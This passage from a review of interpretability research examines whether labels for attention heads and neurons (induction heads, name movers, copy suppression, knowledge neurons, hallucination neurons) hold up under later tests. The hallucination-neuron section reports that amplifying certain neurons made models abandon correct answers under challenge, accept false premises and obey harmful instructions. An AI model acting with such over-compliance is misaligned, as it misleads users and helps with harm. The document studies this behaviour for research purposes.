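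Wang first selected heads whose contribution to the answer seemed to depend on the example labels. Wang then changed the rule in the examples, kept the final pair the same, and measured how far each head's direct contribution moved the model towards the correct label. Heads that moved it at least 5% of the way were "writers", and heads that moved it at least 5% in the wrong direction were "cancellers". Across the six combinations, there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified on both tasks.

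These labels correctly predicted the effects of removing each group on 500 new prompts per combination. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six cases, while zeroing the writers' outputs lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points. In the smallest model, on the threshold task, removing writers lowered the log-probability of the correct label relative to the other label by 0.25, and removing cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups left it almost unchanged, so a researcher who had only removed them together might have concluded that the heads had no effect.

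The accuracy gains are weaker evidence than they look, because the models initially labelled only 54.6% to 60.8% of pairs correctly with just two possible labels. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with averages instead of zeros, accuracy fell slightly in one case, though the relative log-probability of the correct label still rose in all six cases.

Wang also didn't use the standard function-vector score to select heads. That score favours heads that help the correct answer, so a standard list might leave out many cancellers. Wang's study therefore doesn't show that a third of the heads in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments opposed the answer.

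The roles can also change with the task. In the smallest model, the cancellers from the threshold task helped produce antonyms, and removing them lowered the correct antonym's logit by 1.56. "Canceller" therefore describes a head's role only on a particular task. The broader label "function-vector head" fits heads that carry information about a task, whether or not they push towards the right answer.

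### Where induction heads still matter

Induction heads are still important for tasks that depend on patterns within the prompt. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5 models sequences built from reordered chunks of the same tokens. The token "c" is followed by "a" in the chunk "b c a" but by "b" in "c b a", so copying whatever followed any earlier "c" would often fail. Removing all the induction heads reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

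Some induction heads in later layers learned to attend only to matches from the right kind of chunk. In a text that mentioned both San Antonio and San Francisco, one such head used the context to favour "Antonio" after "San". In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the team removed a previous-token head from the layer just before an induction head. The induction head still mostly attended to tokens that had followed earlier matches, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the ones from the right context. This extends the scrubbing result, in which induction heads matched on more than the current token.

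Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested whether models could repeat lists of 14 letters in order. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model normally gave the correct next letter with probability 0.98. This fell to 0.28 after 50 induction heads were removed, compared with 0.90 after 50 random heads were removed. Other comparisons were noisier, and in the base model, removing 25 random heads did slightly more harm than removing 25 induction heads. The task is close to literal copying, so the result mainly supports the copying claim.

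Sabry and Belz also found an effect on few-shot function tasks. In their models trained only on natural text, removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer reduced scores by 14.6% to 22.6%, while removing random heads reduced them by at most 4.2%. But neither this study nor the letter-list study spared function-vector heads, so neither contradicts Yin and Steinhardt.

Kapl and colleagues did spare them, and found that the effect of removing induction heads depended on the model's architecture. One of their models began with four layers and grew during training by copying blocks of layers. Another ran the same block of eight layers twice. When the team removed larger shares of the heads, losing induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in these two models than in a standard one. In the grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original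 four layers. Function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks in all three models.

### The outcome for each claim

The claim that induction heads match and copy repeated patterns has held up. Researchers have found heads that do this in many model families, and removing them hurts performance on tasks that depend on those patterns. The simple account of how the heads find a match has needed revision.

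Later work has narrowed the claim that induction heads are the main cause of in-context learning. The claim holds for small attention-only models, and induction heads remain important in larger models for using repeated or ordered material. But they are not the main cause of few-shot learning in the larger standard models that Yin and Steinhardt tested. Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning as a drop in loss later in the context, and only suggested that induction heads might account for most of it in large models, which is still unproven. Removing induction heads affects that drop more than removing function-vector heads does, but this doesn't show that induction heads account for most of it.

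## What became of the head labels in the indirect-object circuit?

Induction heads also play a part in one of the most studied language model circuits. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The team scored the model by the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 prompts with varied names, places and objects, the average score was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

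"Interpretability in the Wild" proposed that GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object in three steps: it finds the names, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one that remains. The paper assigns these steps to 26 attention heads, which it groups under seven labels.

### How the team labelled the heads

The team worked backwards from the model's output using path patching, a version of activation patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence about three unrelated people, and let the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the logits or the queries of a later head. This separates a head's direct effect on that destination from effects that pass through other heads.

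Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from 0), did the most to raise the score directly. From the last word, they attended mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. The team also calculated each head's output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called these heads name movers.

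Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attended to names but lowered the names' logits. They passed the same copying test 98% of the time when the sign of their output was reversed. The team called them negative name movers and speculated that they hedge the model's predictions, which would lower its loss when it is wrong.

Four heads in layers 7 and 8 affect where the name movers attend. They attend to the second "John", and when the team patched them, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The team called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence. These heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. By reversing the signals separately, the team found that

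score ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

Here P is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed. T works the same way for the name signal, and is 0 if the signal carries an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured score was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

The position signal comes from earlier heads. Three duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Four induction heads attend from the second "John" to the word after the first "John", with help from two previous-token heads. On repeated random tokens, two of the duplicate-token heads and two of the induction heads behaved as labeled, while the others had fuzzier attention patterns.

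In this circuit, the induction heads seem to supply the location of the first "John", not the word that followed it. Activations with the wrong positions did at least 88% as much damage when given to the duplicate-token and induction heads as when given to the S-inhibition heads. Activations with different names in the same positions did less than 8% as much. This supports the claim about position well, but the team didn't work out how the heads encode position and left out some planned checks on the heads' weights.

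When the team removed all three name movers, the score unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They gave eight of these heads the last label, backup name mover. Only four of the eight closely resembled the name movers before the removal, and the team admitted that their cut-off for inclusion was arbitrary.

### The team's own tests

One of Wang and colleagues' three tests of the whole circuit measured its faithfulness. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on the three-name sentences. The circuit's score was within 0.46 of the full model's, so it kept 87% of the performance.

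To test whether the circuit was complete, the team removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two scores stayed close. The scores stayed close when the team removed random sets of heads or all the heads with one label. But a search for the worst cases found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score. These sets mixed heads with different labels, and the team could not explain them.

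To pass the minimality test, a head had to change the circuit's score when removed after some other set of heads. Every head passed, but the required change was only 1% of the original score. With the other two duplicate-token heads already gone, removing head 0.1 cut the circuit's score from 1.90 to 0.60. In a similar test, removing backup head 9.0 cut it only from 0.45 to 0.41.

A circuit with half as many heads and no backup or negative name movers had a faithfulness gap of just 0.1. It did much worse on the easier completeness tests, so testing faithfulness alone would have missed much of what the model can use. Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers ablate the model. None of the three tests checks whether the labels are correct.

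The team tested one prediction of the algorithm by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. The full model's score fell to 1.23, and it preferred "John" to "Mary" 23% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the score was 3.64, so the extra length did not cause the drop. The model seems to rely on detecting repeated names, but it still chose "Mary" far more often than the algorithm can explain.

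### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such prompts. One variant mentions Mary twice, by adding "Mary was happy" before the final clause. Another mentions Mary three times. The algorithm would discard both names, leaving no answer, but the circuit did very well:

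| Prompt | Full model's score | Circuit's score | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit outperformed the model, so it is not a faithful explanation of the model. It did so because the test replaces the signal through every connection outside the circuit with an average. In the published circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads receive information only from the second "John", so the test removes the information that "Mary" also appears twice. The S-inhibition heads then suppress only "John", which leaves "Mary" with the higher score.

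Nainani and colleagues named this S2 Hacking, after S2, the second mention of the subject. It is a by-product of the test, not the way the full model solves the task. For example, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much.

They then searched for new circuits on the two variants and found that all 26 heads were still in use. The new circuits needed only extra connections from the repeated mentions of "Mary", 10 for one variant and 20 for the other. With these connections, the circuits reached a little under 80% of the full model's score. The labels for the heads therefore held up better than the algorithm. The heads still detect and inhibit repeated names on the new prompts, but the algorithm doesn't specify what happens when both names are repeated.

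Word order seems to be part of the answer. The full model's score was more than twice as high when "Mary" came before "John". Head 2.2, a previous-token head, attends much more strongly to whichever name comes first, which may help the model choose. The team left a full explanation to later work.

The object in the sentence also matters, though the algorithm doesn't use it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts and counted an answer as correct only if the model's next word was the right name. The model failed on 93.3% of prompts about "the keys" and on 7.5% of the rest. This scoring is stricter than a comparison between the two names, so the failures don't show that the name movers chose the wrong one.

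Their study also gives a small reason for caution about labels. The latent that best predicted failure had an automatically written label about cryptographic keys, which suggested that the model was confusing two meanings of "keys". But removing the latent didn't improve accuracy on the "keys" prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%.

### Name movers copy more than names

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a model uses the same heads for a task that doesn't involve names. They used the larger GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 small did poorly on the new task. After finding a similar indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium, they gave it prompts that listed, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the pencil's colour.

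Among the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78%) were the same. The heads that had copied names now copied colours. The main difference was that "content-gatherer" heads, which carry information about the object being asked about, replaced the inhibition heads. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to chance for three colours. Blocking randomly chosen heads in the same layers left accuracy almost unchanged, at 49.9%.

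The model's low accuracy on the colour task allowed a further test. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and slightly hurt performance. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and a negative mover head to attend only to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Adjusting the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%. As expected from the original circuit, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contributions to the logits roughly tripled.

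This is good evidence that the mover and inhibition heads work together on more than names, with the inhibition heads marking options to avoid and the mover heads copying from the rest. However, the researchers set the inhibition heads' attention by hand, so the result shows only that the pair can work this way, not that it normally does on this task. The experiment also doesn't directly test heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in GPT-2 small. The name-mover label still describes those heads correctly on the original prompts, but it is probably too specific.

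### Negative name movers suppress copying

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. They concluded that the head mainly acts when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, whether or not it is a name. The head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers that token's logit. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and head 10.7 suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely.

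The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. In 95.7% of cases, the weights also favour attention to the token the model is predicting.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered those tokens' own logits. They then compared the model's predictions with the originals using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

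share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression left) / (divergence with the head's direct effect averaged out)

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of head 10.7's effect, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most. Restricting only the head's attention preserved 95.2% of its effect, while restricting only its output preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained behaviour involves what the head writes. The account doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly. Head 11.10 also suppresses copying, but the 76.9% figure applies only to 10.7.

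The new label also fits the results on the original prompts better. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, head 10.7 stopped opposing "Mary" and even helped it slightly. The label "negative name mover" does not explain this change. A copy suppressor should stop opposing "Mary" because the name movers are no longer predicting it, so there is less to suppress. The case is therefore a relabelling, not just an extension to new text.

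The idea that these heads hedge may still be partly right. Removing head 10.7's direct effect turned the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. But McDougall and colleagues noted that this change could be a side effect of copy suppression.

### Do these heads suppress only false answers?

The same two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, appear in research on prompts that contradict a fact the model can recall. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied how the mechanism for recalling a fact competes with the one for copying from the prompt. A typical prompt states that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, then repeats the sentence without its last word. The two heads push GPT-2 small towards "English".

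Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced most of these results. GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 prompts. When they multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by ten, this rose to 5,274. When they did the same to random heads in the same layers, the model mostly still repeated the false answer.

This could be because the heads selectively suppress answers that the model treats as false, a view that Campregher and colleagues drew from the earlier study. Or the heads might suppress all copying, which helps here only because the text to copy is false. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers replaced the false statement with the true one. If the heads were selective, strengthening them should then do little harm, but it made GPT-2 small's answers worse. The model gave the true answer less than 90% of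 the time with attention multiplied by five, and less than 70% with attention multiplied by ten. Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, also fell below 70% with attention multiplied by ten on its own set of heads.

The swap is a good matched control because it changes only the truth of the statement, not the sentence structure. The result counts strongly against the selective account and agrees with the copy-suppression label. But the heads were operating at many times their normal strength, so the percentages don't measure their effect in ordinary use.

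Another comparison shows that the heads don't recall the facts. In 62% of the prompts used for GPT-2 small, the true answer was part of the subject's name. With attention multiplied by ten, the model answered 71% of these correctly, but only 23% of the rest. Suppressing the false answer seems to help mainly when the prompt also contains the true answer for the model to copy.

The strength of the heads' effects also depends on the kind of answer, such as a place or a language. The direction of the main heads' effects stayed the same across categories in GPT-2 small, but some heads in Pythia-6.9B favoured the true answer in one category and the false one in another. A label based on the average effect of those heads would miss both roles.

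### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads exist because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements. The effect was strongest when they removed middle layers, with later layers making up for about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it could still contribute in GPT-2 small.

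Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary training text in several families of models. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. The model sometimes did better with a head removed.

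Some of the compensation comes from normalization rather than from other heads. Before the model calculates its logits, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this could account for about 30% of self-repair.

In the indirect-object circuit, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. The backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers are predicting it, so removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it more. This supports the label "backup name mover" on the original prompts, but these heads are only one of several causes of the small drop that Wang and colleagues saw.

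### Outcomes

| Original label or claim | Later test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | Merullo and colleagues found mover heads copying colours in GPT-2 Medium | Survived, but the job is probably broader than names |
| Negative name mover | McDougall and colleagues explained 76.9% of head 10.7's effect on web text | Relabelled as copy suppression |
| Heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress only false answers | Campregher and colleagues strengthened them on prompts with true statements | Relabelled as general copy suppression |
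| Backup name mover | McDougall and colleagues found how the heads respond when name movers stop | Survived, as one form of self-repair |
| S-inhibition head | Nainani and colleagues repeated both names; Merullo and colleagues redirected similar heads to colours | Survived, and not limited to the subject |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads, as sources of position | Nainani and colleagues found the same heads in use when both names repeat | Survived a limited test |
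| Previous-token head | Nainani and colleagues compared name orders | Survived, though head 2.2 favours the first name |
| The three-step algorithm | Nainani and colleagues repeated both names | Narrowed to prompts with one repeated name |

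## Do neurons labelled as storing facts or signalling hallucination do so?

The labels in the indirect-object circuit describe what attention heads do with words already in the prompt. A model needs information from its training to recall that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Researchers have looked for that information mainly in neurons, which form a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) in each layer of a transformer.

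### How researchers found knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks in text. The version they used has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and looked for the neurons that express each fact.

They scored neurons with a method called integrated gradients. It raises one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps, measures at each step how sensitive the right answer's probability is to the activation, and adds up the results:

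attribution = a · ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Here a is the neuron's normal activation, P(x) is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron's activation is x, and P′ is the slope of P. For each prompt, the team kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the top score. To filter out neurons that respond to wording or grammar, they then kept only those that passed this cutoff for most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact.

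Across 27,738 facts, this left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the upper layers. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts about different relations. Zeroing a fact's neurons cut the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen for high activation changed the probability by less than 2%.

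The zeroing result is weaker evidence than it looks. The integral above equals P(a) − P(0), so a neuron's attribution is the drop in the answer's probability from zeroing that neuron alone. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.50 with the neuron at zero, the attribution is 0.10. The team chose neurons that lower the answer's probability when zeroed, so it's unsurprising that zeroing them together also lowered it.

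Two other tests were more independent. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on web texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, compared with 0.019 on texts chosen only for mentioning the subject. The team also rewrote the neurons' output vectors to replace one answer with another. The new answer became the model's top choice 34.4% of the time, and never did when the team did the same to random neurons.

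### The same method finds grammar neurons

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same procedure to grammar. They gave BERT sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" had to agree with a noun. The method found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. It identified the plural neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun, and the singular neuron for 93% of pairings with "this" and 75% with "that". Both neurons were in the upper layers, like those for facts, and the method localised some grammatical patterns about as narrowly as it did facts.

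Dai and colleagues' filter was meant to remove grammatical neurons, but it can't do so when grammar is what the prompts have in common. The method can therefore find a few influential neurons for a prediction that involves no fact, so finding them is little evidence that a fact is stored there. This doesn't mean that the neurons for Ireland's capital are about grammar.

Niu and colleagues also found that the neurons had a limited effect on the output. Zeroing them changed which of two words BERT preferred in at most 5.2% of sentence pairs. In an earlier evaluation that they cited, editing facts through knowledge neurons in two larger models succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The plural neuron also seemed to reflect word frequencies. Zeroing it made "scattered" less likely, although the word isn't plural but tends to appear before plural nouns.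 Niu and colleagues concluded that neurons store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

Redundancy may also explain the low success rates. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which several neurons carry the same fact, so the others can recover it when one is missing. A neuron could therefore help store a fact without being the only one that does.

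### Routing neurons in GPT-2

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, argued that supposed knowledge neurons in the last MLP (layer 11) of GPT-2 small do something other than store facts. Balogh had identified a "routing" group of 27 neurons out of 3,072. Seven are usually active on predictable text, and the other 20 are associated with text where the model's next-token predictions are less certain.

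Balogh applied the attribution method to 20 factual prompts and took the top 20 neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to the routing group, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the routing neurons each appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. If the top neurons stored particular facts, different ones should have appeared for prompts about, for example, Paris and Jupiter.

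Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the right answer's probability by an average of 8.0 percentage points. It rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. According to Balogh, these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", so removing them leaves more probability for an answer that attention has already supplied.

The study covers only one layer of one small model. Balogh also acknowledged that the comparison with random neurons exaggerates the overlap, because attribution selects for influential neurons and routing neurons are influential. The rise in probability is also puzzling, because under Dai and colleagues' formula, zeroing a neuron with a positive score should lower the answer's probability. Either some of the top 20 had negative scores, and so weren't knowledge neurons under the original definition, or zeroing the neurons together has a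 different effect than zeroing each one alone.

The study also doesn't settle what happens in BERT, as Balogh noted. BERT's knowledge neurons rarely overlapped between relations, while Balogh's appeared for almost every prompt, so the two studies may have found different kinds of neuron. The label has a plausible replacement for GPT-2's last layer, but there is still little evidence for it. The label is narrowed for BERT, because the neurons affect how strongly the model expresses a fact but nobody has shown that they store it.

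### Causal tracing and editing

Balogh's result leaves open whether facts are stored in earlier layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for stored facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Both runs use the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", but the corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle". The score is how much of the probability of "Seattle" a patch restores.

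Across 1,000 facts tested in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. The team proposed that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about the subject and that attention in later layers copies them to the end of the prompt.

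They tested this with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats one of an MLP's weight matrices, W, as a lookup table. A vector k represents the subject, and W · k is the information the table returns. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME finds a vector v that produces the answer "Paris". It then changes W so that W · k = v, while disturbing the results for other subjects as little as possible. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

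This seemed to confirm that the facts were in those layers. If so, editing a layer should work best on the facts that causal tracing places there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between a fact's tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13. In most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

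Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

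Hase and colleagues argued that causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where someone can override that information. They did not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. They suggested that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. That would explain why ROME works at so many layers, but it also means that a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored beforehand.

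Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with attention heads and truthfulness. They used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 heads. With a standard method of editing activations, editing these heads made the model's answers more truthful than editing random heads. But when they optimised the edits for each set of heads, random heads often did just as well. They then optimised edits to 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of these edits each worked as well as retraining across all the heads, and none of the five heads had scored well on the probes.

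An edit can also change less than it seems to. After Niu and colleagues used ROME to make Rome the capital of Canada, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still described Rome as the capital of Italy. This alone is weak evidence against stored knowledge, because a model might store the two directions of a fact separately. An edit from "dentist" to "lawyer" gives stronger evidence, because the model then recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

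Later studies have not agreed on how useful causal tracing is for choosing where to edit:

- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The correlation across layers between tracing results and editing success was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other. These figures compare layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared facts, so even the 0.98 doesn't contradict them.
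- *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three different wordings. The results pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20.
- *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the averaged tracing pattern in Gemma-2-2B and used it to choose layers 3 to 10 for editing.
- *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tried to correct the failures of AI agents in five families of models, in some cases by training only the layers that causal tests had picked out. It proposed two rules for when this would pay off, and both failed on new families.

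Some researchers still consider the case for storage in MLPs strong. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) bases that view on many probing and editing studies, though the results on editing weaken the evidence from the editing studies. The claim that middle-layer MLPs help recall facts has held up on average, but the effect for an individual fact often peaks in another layer. The assumption that tracing a fact shows where to edit it failed in the models that Hase and colleagues tested.

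### Hallucination neurons

Researchers have also looked for neurons that signal when a model is about to state something false. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for them in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they calculated

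contribution = length of the neuron's output vector / length of the MLP's total output

They then trained a linear classifier to tell false answers from true ones using these contributions. The training penalised the use of many neurons, so the classifier gave most neurons a weight of zero. They called the neurons with positive weights, fewer than 0.1% of the total, H-neurons.

On new trivia questions, half of which the models had answered wrongly, the classifiers were 70% to 84% accurate, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used random neurons. They also did better than the random-neuron classifiers on biomedical questions, with 66% to 76% accuracy. Accuracy varied more on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist. It was 96.7% for Llama 3.3 70B but 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing.

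The causal experiment measured "over-compliance", the tendency to go along with a user at the expense of truth or safety, which is broader than hallucination. The team multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions, though not at every step. The label therefore combines two claims: the neurons' activity predicts false answers, and strengthening the neurons makes a model more compliant.

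### Do hallucination neurons work in other domains?

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested the first claim in six domains, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a separate classifier for each domain and tested each one on all six.

They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. If two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two true answers score 0.6 and 0.2, the false answer scores higher in three of the four false-true pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and anything below 0.5 means the classifier tends to score true answers higher than false ones.

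The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. The gap appeared in all five models and ranged from 0.160 to 0.294. The table gives the averages over the five models.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
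| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

Some results were far below chance. In one model, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions. Some test sets were small, with as few as 26 answers.

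The domains also involve different tasks, such as judging whether a financial phrase is positive or negative and spotting vulnerabilities in code. Vaddi and Vaddi counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, but a mistake on these tasks isn't obviously the same behaviour as inventing a fact. The classifiers may have failed to transfer partly because they were detecting different kinds of error.

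Classifiers transfer better between sets of factual questions. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on trivia, biomedical questions and web searches, and found AUROCs of 0.626 to 0.868 when they tested each on the other two sets. But no neuron was selected for all three. In 19 of the 22 selections across the three sets, the neuron's activity closely tracked that of at least one neuron outside the selected set. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the training method picks one more or less arbitrarily, so a classifier can detect a real signal even if the neurons it uses have no special role. Detectors built on single neurons can also be unreliable. Kadir and colleagues tried to detect when a model was retrieving a network address. Their detectors based on one dimension of an attention head's output fell below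 chance on new data in three of five models, while those based on whole heads still worked.

These results narrow the claim about prediction, since a classifier trained on general questions works on other factual questions but poorly on very different tasks. They do not refute the causal claim, because a classifier's fixed weights can stop predicting errors in a new domain even if the neurons still affect behaviour there. To refute that claim, researchers would have to repeat the compliance tests while strengthening the same neurons, and find no more effect than from strengthening similar random neurons.

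Later interventions measured whether answers were correct, which is a different outcome. Vaddi and Vaddi multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 in three models, and error rates changed by less than one percentage point. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) found that intervening on neurons associated with medical hallucinations had no clear advantage over intervening on random ones. When Cavus and colleagues zeroed the neurons in Gemma 3 4B, its accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. If the neurons caused false answers, accuracy should have risen. They didn't check whether zeroing the neurons had damaged the model's general abilities.

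The name "hallucination neuron" is therefore reasonable for a neuron that helps predict false answers to factual questions, but misleading if it suggests that the neuron causes them. None of these later studies repeated the compliance tests, so it is not yet known whether the claim about over-compliance holds up.

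## How accurate are labels written from a component's most active examples?

Researchers found knowledge neurons and hallucination neurons by starting from a behaviour and looking for the components behind it. Another common approach is to start from a component and look for what activates it. Researchers can label neurons and latents in bulk this way because they don't need a theory in advance of what each one does.

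### The procedure

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts or images and record the component's activation on each one.
2. Take the inputs with the highest activations, and have a person or a language model describe what they have in common.
3. Score the description by how well it predicts the component's activations on a sample of inputs.

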